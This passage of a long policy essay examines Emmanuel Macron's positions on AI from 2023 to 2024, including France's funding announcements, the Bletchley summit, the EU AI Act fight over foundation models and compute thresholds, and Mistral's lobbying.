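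Macron took 16 minutes to answer. He began with the 2018 strategy and its €1.5 billion, which he thought had left France well placed in continental Europe. He said Britain was a little ahead and had produced "some great champions", while the United States and China were moving much faster than the French and other Europeans. He told Mensch his priority was "to do things at the same time" (The French Tech Journal). In remarks reported elsewhere, he wanted to combine investment and regulation.

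Before arriving at VivaTech, Macron tweeted that he wanted France to be "the champion" in AI, The Innovator reported. At the fair he promised to "invest like crazy". *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023), a report in the American business magazine *Fortune*, centred on that phrase.

### What the €500 million was for

The main sum Macron announced was €500 million to "create champions" in AI, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). According to *France 2030* (2023), a French government press release issued two days later, the money would go to between five and ten universities and schools, chosen by an international jury, to turn them into leading centres of AI research and teaching. The funding was therefore for academic institutions rather than companies like Mistral. The government wanted to keep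 at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and to double the number of highly trained specialists.

Companies would benefit less directly from better-trained recruits and more computing power. The state planned to expand the Jean Zay supercomputer and to build a much larger machine with the EU by 2025. It also offered €40 million for shared resources, such as open training data that reflected French and European characteristics, and €25 million to help smaller businesses adopt AI. All of this came out of the existing €54 billion France 2030 plan. The government put total spending on AI at nearly €2.2 billion over five years, but it listed €1.5 billion in public money and €506 million in private money, which add up to about €2 billion.

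Macron also announced an international contest in "IA générale". The French government described the aim as supporting AI "d'usage général", or general-purpose AI. The contest is therefore weak evidence that Macron wanted France to build a superhuman machine, although "IA générale" can suggest one with human-level abilities in every area. Over several months, leading teams would test their models on increasingly difficult tasks, such as solving problems and producing content, and the organisers would compare the results on standard measures.

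The organisers could have used the same arrangement to test safety, since if they can test how well a model solves chemistry problems, they can also test whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. But the published outline covered only performance, and the practical details were still to come. Trustworthy AI was one of several priorities the government listed for the wider strategy, but none of the money announced that week was specifically for research on catastrophic risk.

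### Too slow and too rigid

At VivaTech, Macron said of Europe, "We're too far behind in terms of innovation and we're regulating too slowly" (Outlook India). Critics of European regulation usually argue instead that too much of it holds back innovation. Macron called the EU talks on the AI Act a "good debate", but expected the final rules to rest on assumptions that were "almost already obsolete". He was therefore "very cautious" about making them too rigid.

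Macron had a point about obsolescence. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist. The proposal regulated AI by its uses, and a general model that the same company might use in both a toy and a recruitment tool fit poorly into that scheme. The Parliament was trying to fix this, and on the day he spoke it adopted a version of the Act with new duties for developers of generative AI, which produces text and images.

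His digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, objected that the Parliament was using the Act to solve "too many problems at once" (Newsio's *Macron*, a repost of a CNBC report). The French government was therefore worried both that the Act would be out of date and that the Parliament had gone too far in updating it. These worries are compatible, since rules fitted too closely to the chatbots of 2023 might also age badly. One solution is a law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities but leaves the list of tests to a code that experts revise every year. Voluntary principles would be just as flexible, but developers could ignore them. The difference matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, but Macron's reported remarks do not show which kind of flexibility he wanted.

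Macron said "the worst scenario" would be a Europe that invested much less than the Americans and the Chinese "but starts by creating regulation". He thought this could happen and did not support it (AFP). In 2018 he had told the UNESCO audience that regulation helped innovation by building trust. In 2023 he still encouraged the EU to pass rules as soon as possible, according to AFP, but he now described rules without investment as a danger. If Europe had to close the investment gap before regulating, it might wait a very long time, because American companies were also increasing their spending.

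### A "global regulation"

Macron told the American business channel CNBC at the fair the same day, "I think we need a global regulation." He added that all the players agreed on the need for rules, "even the U.S. players" (Newsio). Altman's request to the senators gave some support to this claim about U.S. companies, although a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose any particular rule.

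He suggested the G7 and the OECD as good places to develop it. On stage he also mentioned UNESCO, and he wanted Britain and the United States in the discussions (Outlook India). Rules agreed in the G7 or the OECD could cover OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which would be a large achievement, but they would not bind China, which belongs to neither group and which Macron himself ranked second in the field. UNESCO was more global, since China was a member and the United States was about to rejoin, but its main work on AI so far had been on ethics.

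The harms he named to CNBC were familiar from his 2018 speeches. He wanted language models to be "safe" and unbiased, and he thought people had a right to know when AI had made a photo or video they were looking at. He also wanted whatever society forbids to be forbidden in the models (Newsio). This last principle goes beyond his examples and covers some catastrophic misuse, since helping someone build a biological weapon is illegal. It is less useful against loss of control, where the danger comes from a system doing things nobody asked for.

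Macron gave no reason in the published extracts for wanting the rules to be global. Europe can require labels on AI images in its own market, as the AI Act later did, but a danger that crosses borders, such as an engineered epidemic, needs a wider rule. A global rule would also help French companies, because their American rivals would face the same costs. The commercial reason seems more likely, since Macron spent the day talking about catching up with those rivals and did not, in the reported remarks, mention epidemics or similar dangers.

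Barrot expected some core principles for the G7 and like-minded countries to start emerging by the end of the year. That autumn the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. This was much less than the "regulation" Macron had asked for.

### The *Fortune* headline

The morning after the speech, *Fortune* ran a piece by Vanham and Gordon and reported in its headline that Macron "isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity". The only direct quotation from him in the piece is his promise to invest like crazy. It follows a sentence about American AI leaders warning Washington to regulate the technology before it destroyed humanity. In Paris, by contrast, Macron was urging start-ups to catch up "rather than threatening to regulate or tax them".

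This contrast is weak evidence for the headline. Macron could have worried about extinction and still wanted French companies to grow. Altman and Hassabis, for example, signed the statement while their companies raced to build more capable models. The contrast with Washington was also exaggerated, because Macron called for regulation that same day, both on stage and in his CNBC interview.

Vanham was at VivaTech, so he may have based his impression on more than he quoted. He was also writing a short daily newsletter for executives, much of it about nuclear fusion and hydrogen. The accounts from AFP, Outlook India and CNBC do not include any remark by Macron about extinction. Macron may have touched on the subject, since his answer lasted 16 minutes and these reports quote only a small part of it. But if he had dismissed the fear of human extinction two weeks after the heads of the leading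 AI companies endorsed it, reporters would probably have quoted him.

Extinction does not appear to have been one of Macron's main subjects at VivaTech. The headline makes a stronger claim, that he had considered the danger and was not worried, but this is an editor's summary of his opinion, and the article does not support it.

### Bletchley Park without Macron

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, addressed the risk of catastrophe much more directly. He invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported less than two weeks before the summit that Macron had not decided whether to attend. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023) reported on the opening day that he was not attending. He spent the two days visiting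 Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

Macron's absence from Bletchley Park is weak evidence that he was indifferent. Joe Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris, and Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada also planned to skip the event. When Bloomberg published its report, Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader who had signed up besides the host, Rishi Sunak. The war between Israel and Hamas had begun three weeks earlier and was occupying much of heads of government's attention. Still, Macron made time for AI when it suited his plans, spending an afternoon at VivaTech and later hosting his own AI summit.

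Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, represented France at the summit. A photograph in Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* (2023) shows him with Sunak, Harris and Meloni. He urged the EU to "innovate" before regulating AI (CSActu), which was close to what Macron had said in June. Asked about participating countries' human rights records, he said the summit was "not the right place" for that discussion (Computer Weekly, *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*).

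### What France agreed to

France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. Its central passage is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones then available. The governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and named misuse and loss of control as sources of the danger.

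The Bletchley Declaration went well beyond anything in Macron's reported remarks at VivaTech. By endorsing it, the French state accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm and that governments urgently needed to understand the danger better. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

The declaration's commitments were weak compared with the risks it described. Countries promised to share evidence, support research and develop risk-based policies, allowing for "national circumstances". They also recognised the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, wording consistent with the French government's position. The declaration assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to companies building frontier models, but imposed no legal duty on them.

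On the second day, a smaller group made up of France, nine other countries and the EU met ten companies, including Mistral, to discuss safety tests (UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023)). The participating governments committed to developing state-led evaluation and safety research as far as their circumstances allowed. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Mistral had released its first model in September for anyone to download, so its next one would have to be tested before release for the test to be of much use.

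The closest thing to a comment from Macron in the summit documents is a statement by a spokesperson for the French presidency. The spokesperson said France welcomed the effort to "analyse, understand and respond to the risks that certain Frontier AI models could cause" and was ready to take part over the long term (UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023)). The wording is cautious, referring only to risks that "certain" models "could" cause, without specifying them. The statement shows that Macron's own office, and not only the finance ministry, publicly accepted frontier risk as a subject for international work, but not how seriously Macron himself took it.

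IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from a Paris international affairs institute, criticised the British organisers for concentrating on existential risks and loss of control. It argued that many other problems needed attention, above all the general unreliability of models and their use for manipulation. The French government had also made reliability the subject of one of its "grand challenges" in 2018. The complaint about balance is reasonable, but unreliability and loss of control overlap. If developers cannot make a model follow instructions reliably, it is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and could be a disaster in a system that runs an electricity grid.

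### How France came to host the next summit

Britain wanted the meetings to continue, and leaders agreed on a follow-up on the sidelines at Bletchley, according to Fox News. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit about a year later. In a French press release, Barrot called it "natural" for France to host the second edition and described the country as a European leader in AI. In the same release, Le Maire acknowledged that some developments and uses of AI posed security risks and said international cooperation was the best way to deal with them. The English version quoted by Fox News has Barrot referring to the "Artificial Intelligence Security Summit", although the official name used "Safety", because the French *sécurité* can mean either.

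Hosting a later summit gave France more influence than signing the declaration did. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that Britain had had considerable freedom to set an agenda that suited its own AI goals. South Korea and France would now have the same opportunity. Sunak had used Britain's summit to draw other governments' attention to catastrophic risk. Macron could keep that focus or replace it with investment, and Britain had no way to hold him to its agenda.

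Participants at Bletchley Park suggested giving the companies' voluntary promises a legal basis and requiring developers, in some circumstances, to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. They also discussed whether governments should test models early in training, and debated the risks and benefits of open-source models, a subject of direct interest to Mistral. According to the UK government, they agreed to return to these proposals at the South Korean and French summits. The declaration's signatories expected to meet again in 2024, but the French summit did not take place until February 2025.

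## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023, France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI while its negotiators in Brussels tried to keep foundation models out of the AI Act's binding rules. The French government accepted legal duties for risky uses of AI, such as recruitment, but wanted codes of conduct for the companies that build the underlying models. The final law gave those companies binding duties, and Macron criticised it in Toulouse three days after the negotiators reached agreement.

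### Regulating models or regulating their uses

Under the Commission's original proposal, a French company selling recruitment software built on OpenAI's GPT-4 would have had to check the software for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. OpenAI would have had no comparable duties, because it had supplied only a general model. The version of the Act that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have given OpenAI duties as well.

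By the autumn, negotiators had provisionally agreed on a tiered approach, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Developers of the most powerful models, which could threaten public health, safety or human rights, would face stricter controls on their data and on how they reduced risks. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council envisaged testers trying to get round a model's safeguards before its release, and outside reviewers examining the model and its training data for bias and security problems afterwards.

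Arthur Mensch of Mistral opposed regulating models at all. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes him comparing a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. Mensch saw nothing in the behaviour of foundation models that justified treating them differently.

His comparison works well for a harm such as biased recruitment, which depends heavily on what the software company does with the model. It works less well for catastrophic misuse, because a sufficiently capable model could give an attacker knowledge he lacks, such as how to write malware, which C does not provide. Banning the harmful use also adds little, because making a biological weapon is already a crime and someone planning to make one will not register as a provider of high-risk AI. The developer is the one who can test the model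 beforehand and decide not to release it. Mensch's argument was stronger for the models his own company had released by then, which were small and much less capable than GPT-4.

Researchers who wanted binding duties also argued that it was unfair to put nearly all the legal burden on small companies that build on foundation models. The models are unreliable, even their designers don't fully understand how they work, and a small company can't inspect a model's training data or repair its faults. The researchers expected this burden to damage French and European industry. Their argument directly challenged the French government's position, because far more French companies were likely to build on foundation models than to train them.

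### The three-country paper

On 10 November, Euractiv (2023) reported that French opposition, supported by Germany and Italy, had put the entire law at risk. Parliament officials walked out of talks because they objected to changing the law's basic concepts, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). A week later, Macron backed the French position in a video message to a start-up event in Paris. He wanted the law to "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", and regulation to be "controlled, not punitive", as quoted in English in Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

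That weekend the press obtained *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint position paper by Italy, France and Germany. The three governments supported the AI Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, arguing that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles the G7 had just agreed.

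The mandatory part was a "model card" that every developer would publish for each foundation model. It would explain the model's capabilities and limits, and the three governments suggested including its size, its intended use, any studies of bias and security test results. Developers' own best practices would set the standard. A European governance body could help write guidelines and check that companies applied them. Companies would have an easy way to report breaches of the code to this body.

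The proposal included no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, governments could introduce sanctions after an observation period, but only once they had analysed the failures and carried out an impact assessment. That could take years. The proposal relied mainly on disclosure. If a company's testers found that its new model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, the company would have to describe its security tests in the model card, but nothing in the paper explicitly required it to fix the model or delay the release.

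France had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration less than three weeks earlier. The declaration attributed possible catastrophic harm to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the joint paper attributed risk to how models are used. These positions are compatible on misuse, since a dangerous capability must be used before it harms anyone. They are harder to reconcile on loss of control, which the declaration also named, because that danger comes from the system's own behaviour rather than the purpose someone chose for it.

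The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach" with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Tiers would have spared smaller European developers and put most of the burden on American ones. But Mistral hoped to catch up with those American companies, and would have moved into the stricter tier if it succeeded.

An anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". But Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for AI, thought negotiators should be open to changing the proposed rules for models as long as they kept the transparency requirements, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023). Spain held the Council presidency and needed a text that both the Parliament and the large member states could accept.

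Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, belonged to Renew, the same political group as Macron's party. He had already told Le Monde (2023) in October that voluntary commitments were not enough, "as we saw with social networks". He also suspected that large companies liked to talk about distant existential risks because it drew attention from immediate problems. He therefore wanted binding rules but did not share the Bletchley summit's priorities. Many supporters of duties for foundation models were mainly concerned about bias, privacy and unreliable products.

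A group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that an AI Act without foundation models would be a historic failure. The next day, ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, had called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one and urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims.

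### The agreement and Macron's speech in Toulouse

Negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023. The next day, the Council of the EU (2023) called it a historic achievement that kept an "extremely delicate" balance. The agreement included binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful ones. It did not cover AI used exclusively for military or defence purposes, which left out the autonomous weapons Macron had objected to in 2018.

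A French government press release confirms that Macron was in Toulouse on Monday 11 December to meet local participants in France 2030. According to *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, a report on the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice, he worried that Europe would have the world's toughest rules for foundation models. The report quotes him as saying that Europe could decide to regulate "much faster and much more strongly" than its main competitors, but would then regulate things it no longer produced or invented, which he said was "never a good idea".

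Macron was objecting to rules much stricter than those of Europe's rivals, and he then spoke of revisiting the law, not abandoning it. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented this as a rejection of EU regulation of AI in general, but its own quotations support the narrower reading. Both reports are in English and their translations differ slightly, so his argument is more reliably reported than his exact wording.

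His argument had three steps:

1. Europe was far behind the United States and China, and Britain, France's closest rival in Europe, would not have these restrictions.
2. If Europe regulated more strictly than its rivals, companies would develop the technology elsewhere, and Europe would be writing rules for other people's products.
3. If Europe lost "leaders or pioneers" as a result, it would have to return to the rules and examine them again.

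### What the Act requires of developers

The AI Act imposes lighter duties on most developers than the phrase "world's toughest regime" suggests. These duties depend on how powerful a model is and whether the developer releases it openly.

| Type of general-purpose model | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| Any model, unless exempt | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; give information to companies building on the model; have a policy for respecting EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training data |
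| Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary of training data |
| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | All four general duties; test the model, including against attackers; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks |

The Act's introductory text gives examples of systemic risks, including help with making chemical or biological weapons, disruption of critical sectors, models that copy themselves, and loss of control. The duties concerning systemic risk are therefore the part of the law most relevant to catastrophic risk. A developer can use a code of practice to show compliance, which resembles the French proposal, but the duties are binding. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

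The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. These operations are individual additions and multiplications. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors, among the best AI chips available in 2023, would need roughly nine or ten months to perform that many at typical efficiency. The developer of a model above this threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

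Training compute is a rough measure. It tends to rise with capability, and developers can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. But they keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be more dangerous than one trained with more in 2023.

Mistral's models at the end of 2023 were almost certainly far below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Mistral 7B, the company's first model, has about 7.3 billion parameters. To reach 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would have had to train it on

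10^25 ÷ (6 × 7.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 230 trillion. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released on the day of the political agreement, uses about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, and the same calculation gives nearly 130 trillion. Meta had trained its Llama 2 models that year on 2 trillion. Mistral did not publish its own figures, but it is very unlikely to have used fifty times as much data as Meta.

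Both Mistral models were also open, so under the new rules the company would mainly have needed a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, claimed in March 2024 that no available model had reached the threshold. This was probably wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published a number.

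When the negotiators reached agreement, Mistral therefore had no model that the systemic-risk duties would have covered. But the duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, and by then Mistral had probably exceeded the threshold. Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, at about twice the threshold. Bruegel had thought the threshold might eventually cover all new large models. Macron's concern makes more sense if it was about the company Mistral hoped to become.

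Bruegel also points out a drawback of regulating open models more lightly. Their safeguards are easier to remove, and the law leaves much of the responsibility for testing the models to the companies that adapt them, but a malicious user who adapts one will not carry out the tests.

### Would rivals escape the rules?

Macron's comparison with other countries was only partly right. Britain had no equivalent law. In the United States, Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. China already had binding rules, though with different aims, including control of chatbots' political content. It had quickly adopted strict measures for companies marketing general-purpose AI, according to *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a study by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne.

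The AI Act, like the GDPR, applies to foreign companies that serve the European market. OpenAI has to follow the rules if it offers GPT-4 in Paris, just as Mistral does. Some technology executives threatened to leave because of the proposal. In a reply quoted by Kramer Levin, Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, said none would, because the EU was the biggest digital market.

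A strict European law could still hurt European companies more than American ones. An American developer can release a product at home first and bring it to Europe later, while a French start-up usually needs its home market from the beginning. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and testers over much higher revenue. Both effects are small when the law requires only a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but they would matter more to a European company just above the threshold.

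Macron's claim that Europe would regulate what it did not produce is both a complaint and a prediction. The complaint is weak, because countries routinely set safety standards for imported cars and medicines, and a country that imports all its AI has even more need of rules to protect its citizens. The prediction that regulation would drive developers away is a better argument, but Macron offered little evidence for it in the reported remarks. On the day he spoke in Toulouse, Mistral announced that it had raised another €385 million. The agreement had not frightened off its investors, although most of them had probably decided to invest before seeing its terms.

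Reviewing the law was sensible because the field changes so quickly, and the Act itself provides for regular evaluations. But Macron mentioned only the loss of leading companies as grounds for a review. A serious accident or a new model with dangerous capabilities would be an equally good reason to review the rules and perhaps make them stricter.

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition and digital chief, replied to Macron in the *Financial Times* that the law would "not harm innovation and research, but actually enhance it", because it gave developers of foundation models clear rules (quoted in Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack*). According to ANSA (2024), she also expected it to make the market more predictable. Macron had made a similar point about regulation and trust to a UNESCO audience in 2018. Clear rules help a start-up that wants to sell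 to banks or hospitals, but in December 2023 many details still depended on standards and codes that nobody had written, so the certainty Vestager promised would take years to arrive.

### From global rules to European restraint

In June 2023 Macron called for "a global regulation" of AI and complained that Europe was regulating too slowly. Six months later he warned against regulating faster than Europe's competitors. His call for global rules is fairly easy to reconcile with that warning. If every country imposes the same duties, no company gains by relocating, whereas duties imposed only in Europe could put European companies at a disadvantage.

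The three-country paper makes this explanation less convincing. The G7's principles were the closest thing to a global rule in late 2023, and France, Germany and Italy wanted to build on them through codes that initially carried no penalties. If the French government had wanted strong global regulation, it could have presented binding European duties as a first step and pressed the other G7 countries to match them. The GDPR had followed roughly this route, and Macron had praised it in 2018 for becoming a global standard.

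His emphasis on speed also changed, although both statements fit a preference for quick but light rules. In June he was already "very cautious" about rigidity. By December he was judging European rules more strictly, by how they compared with rivals' requirements as well as by whether they worked.

### Mistral, Cédric O and the French position

Verfassungsblog attributes the three-country paper to pressure from European AI companies, naming Mistral and the German firm Aleph Alpha. At a meeting of start-ups and investors in Marseille in late November, Breton criticised French AI companies that wanted to weaken the Act and singled out Mistral, according to HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a technology company's blog. He said Mistral was defending its own business, not the general interest.

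The matter was more sensitive because Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, was now advising Mistral and held shares in it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticised the Parliament's version of the Act. AI Business' *France* quotes his claim that the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models.

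O presented this as an argument about European industry, while Mensch said his concern was good regulation. Mensch accepted that governments should regulate harmful uses but objected to rules on the models themselves. Both men had a financial interest in lighter rules for models, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. O was talking about the Parliament's earlier text, which had no compute threshold and gave all developers of foundation models wider duties. His claim would be an exaggeration if applied to the final Act, whose duties a company of Mistral's size could meet.

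It is difficult to tell how much Mistral influenced Macron. He had wanted French AI champions since 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and his finance and digital ministers shared his concern about regulation, so he might have taken the same position without any lobbying. But Mensch had raised the same concern with him on stage in June, and the position France adopted in November closely matched Mensch's. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute IFRI, later told RFI, the French international broadcaster, that France "wanted to protect this French nugget" in the negotiations, though her remark does not show that Mistral persuaded the government to do so.

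In late February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that France had fought for a European champion that was now working with an American giant. Macron's idea of sovereignty had always allowed for such partnerships, but they weakened the case for special treatment.

GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire*, a commentary on the country's business-friendly turn, describes the French effort to dilute the Act as unsuccessful. The effort did fail on the main question, since the Act imposed binding duties on developers, with a stricter tier. But the final law also exempted most open models from some duties, left much of the detail to codes of practice, and delayed fines for developers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. France had asked for much the same, although other governments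 and companies wanted these features too.

### France's vote in February 2024

The December agreement still needed the approval of the member states. France could not block it alone, and even with Germany and Italy it would have needed a fourth country. By the end of January 2024, the German government had decided to support the text, which left France with little chance of stopping it.

On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the Act. Reuters, citing an anonymous EU diplomatic official, reported that France had dropped its opposition on the strict conditions that the law balance transparency against the protection of business secrets and limit the administrative burden on high-risk AI systems. The official said the aim was to let companies in the EU develop competitive AI models.

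These conditions concerned how the Commission and national authorities would apply the Act, because the ambassadors did not reopen the text. The condition on business secrets mattered most to companies like Mistral. A detailed summary of training data would help authors and publishers find out whether a company had used their work, but it could also show competitors how the company had built its model. In the reported conditions, France did not ask for any change to the duties on systemic risk.

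## The "existential battle" for competitiveness, 2024

By the spring of 2024 the AI Act was almost law, and Macron discussed AI mainly as part of a broader fear that Europe was falling behind. On 13 March the national AI commission, an expert group led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, gave him a report recommending public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years. In April he said at the Sorbonne that Europe could die. In May he called AI "an existential battle", meaning one over Europe's ability to create wealth.

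### The Sorbonne speech

Macron spoke at the Sorbonne for nearly two hours on 25 April 2024, six weeks before the European elections. The poet Paul Valéry had written after the First World War that civilisations now knew they were mortal. Macron (2024) argued that Europe was mortal too, and that whether it died depended entirely on its own choices (*Discorso di Emmanuel Macron nell'anfiteatro dell'Università Sorbona di Parigi*, a French transcript on an Italian university's site).

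He gave three reasons for alarm: Europe was rearming too slowly, its economic model no longer worked, and its culture and democratic values were losing ground. He discussed AI mostly as part of the economic argument. Between 1993 and 2022, he said, GDP per head had grown by nearly 60% in the United States and by less than 30% in Europe. He thought Europe could not keep the world's strictest social and environmental standards while investing less than its competitors and trading more naively than they did. He argued that AI and the move away from fossil fuels were now determining where capital and workers would go, and that a continent with such a generous welfare system needed to keep them.

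Macron put AI first on his list of five sectors in which Europe should lead the world by 2030. The others were quantum computing, space, biotechnology and new forms of energy. He said Europe had 3% of the world's computing capacity and needed at least 20% by 2030 or 2035 to be a credible player. Because the world total keeps growing, Europe's capacity would have to grow by a larger factor than its share. If global capacity grew tenfold by 2035, Europe would need 10 × 20/3, or about 67 times what it had in 2024. He gave no source for the 3%, and "computing capacity" could mean all data centres or only the machines suited to AI.

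To catch up, Macron wanted exemptions from competition rules for AI and green technology. The EU limits national subsidies so that rich member states can't outbid poor ones for the same factory, but he argued that China and the United States already subsidised their industries heavily. He also cited estimates that Europe needed to invest an extra €650 billion to €1 trillion a year in areas including defence, AI and decarbonisation, and proposed at least doubling what the EU could spend jointly. France could only request this increase, because the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member government.

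This time he criticised European regulation in general, without singling out the AI Act as he had in Toulouse. He said European rules had often been useful but had sometimes gone "beaucoup trop dans le détail" (into far too much detail) and put European companies at a disadvantage. He proposed several waves of simplification, beginning with small businesses, while keeping the main goals. He also praised the single market for replacing 27 sets of rules with one, and by that standard the AI Act was itself a simplification.

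Macron used the language of survival for other subjects too. He said the war in Ukraine had brought an "existential risk" to the continent. He called creating a democratic order online "une question de survie" (a matter of survival), because Europeans did not control the platforms where their children grew up and voters formed their opinions. He repeated his warning about Europe in an interview published by *The Economist* on 2 May, describing threats to its security, prosperity and democracy.

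### The Élysée meeting

On 21 May, the day before VivaTech opened, Macron gathered researchers, company founders, politicians and EU commissioners at the Élysée. Meta's Yann LeCun and Mistral investor Eric Schmidt were among the expected guests. Macron told them that AI was "an existential battle, on which our ability to create wealth will depend" (translated in Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*, Euronews).

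The second half of that sentence explains the first. If Europe lost the battle, American and Chinese companies would collect most of the profits from AI, and European governments would have less to tax and spend. This could be very damaging, but Europeans would survive and could try again. The researchers who signed the 2023 extinction statement were worried about an irreversible loss. Macron had used "existential" about Ukraine a month earlier, so the word was probably a habit of speech and not a reply to the researchers.

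Even as an economic claim, "existential" was an exaggeration. Europe largely failed to build the dominant search engines, smartphones and social networks, and as a result it grew more slowly and came to depend on foreign firms. Macron could answer that AI will affect far more of the economy than smartphones did. Falling behind would then do more economic damage, but it still wouldn't threaten Europe's survival.

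By exaggerating the stakes, Macron made safety tests harder to argue for, though he did not say that companies should skip them. Delaying a model to test it may well be worthwhile if the developer only loses some sales, but hardly any precaution looks justified if the delay threatens Europe's survival. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction also argue from enormous stakes, but theirs favour caution.

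He said Europe had to fight in five areas: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Safety was not a separate area, although it could come under governance. He repeatedly described the effort as European as well as French and promised to start with a Franco-German initiative, but gave no details (Davies). The next day he posted that "we can" make France "un leader incontesté de l'IA", an undisputed leader in AI. Brussels Signal's *Macron pledges to make France the leader in AI* (2024) reported this as a vow to make France "the" undisputed leader in Europe, a firmer and slightly different promise.

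### The money of May 2024

Most of the money was for people. Davies reported €400 million for nine universities, but the amounts listed in the French government's *L'IA comme un accelerateur et un differentiateur d'innovation* (2024), a press release issued the next day, add up to €360 million. Paris Sciences et Lettres would get €75 million, and Grenoble and the Institut Polytechnique de Paris €70 million each. Four of the other six would get €20 million each. The nine centres appear to be the winners of the competition that Macron announced at VivaTech in June 2023 with a budget of €500 million, so he was largely delivering on an earlier promise.

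Macron also set a target of training 100,000 specialists a year, up from 40,000. Davies's wording, "40,000 to 100,000 people per year", could be read as a range, but Macron made the meaning clear in his speech at the Grand Palais in February 2025. The state would provide a quarter of the money for a "significant" new investment fund. Its advisory council on digital affairs would get €10 million to hold public debates and "cafés" about AI around the country, because Macron did not want ordinary citizens to be left behind.

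In the same release, the French government claimed that the most powerful current models had been "trained or developed in France", and named Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Mistral Large. This was wrong, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier, outperformed all three on most standard tests. The list also shows how loosely the government understood sovereignty, since two of its three examples of French success belonged to an American company.

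One of the government's announcements, a programme to evaluate advanced AI, potentially concerned safety. The government listed it with the contest for general-purpose models that Macron had promised in 2023. Such evaluations can cover dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, but the release includes no budget for the programme and no description of what it would test for.

### Seoul, the same afternoon

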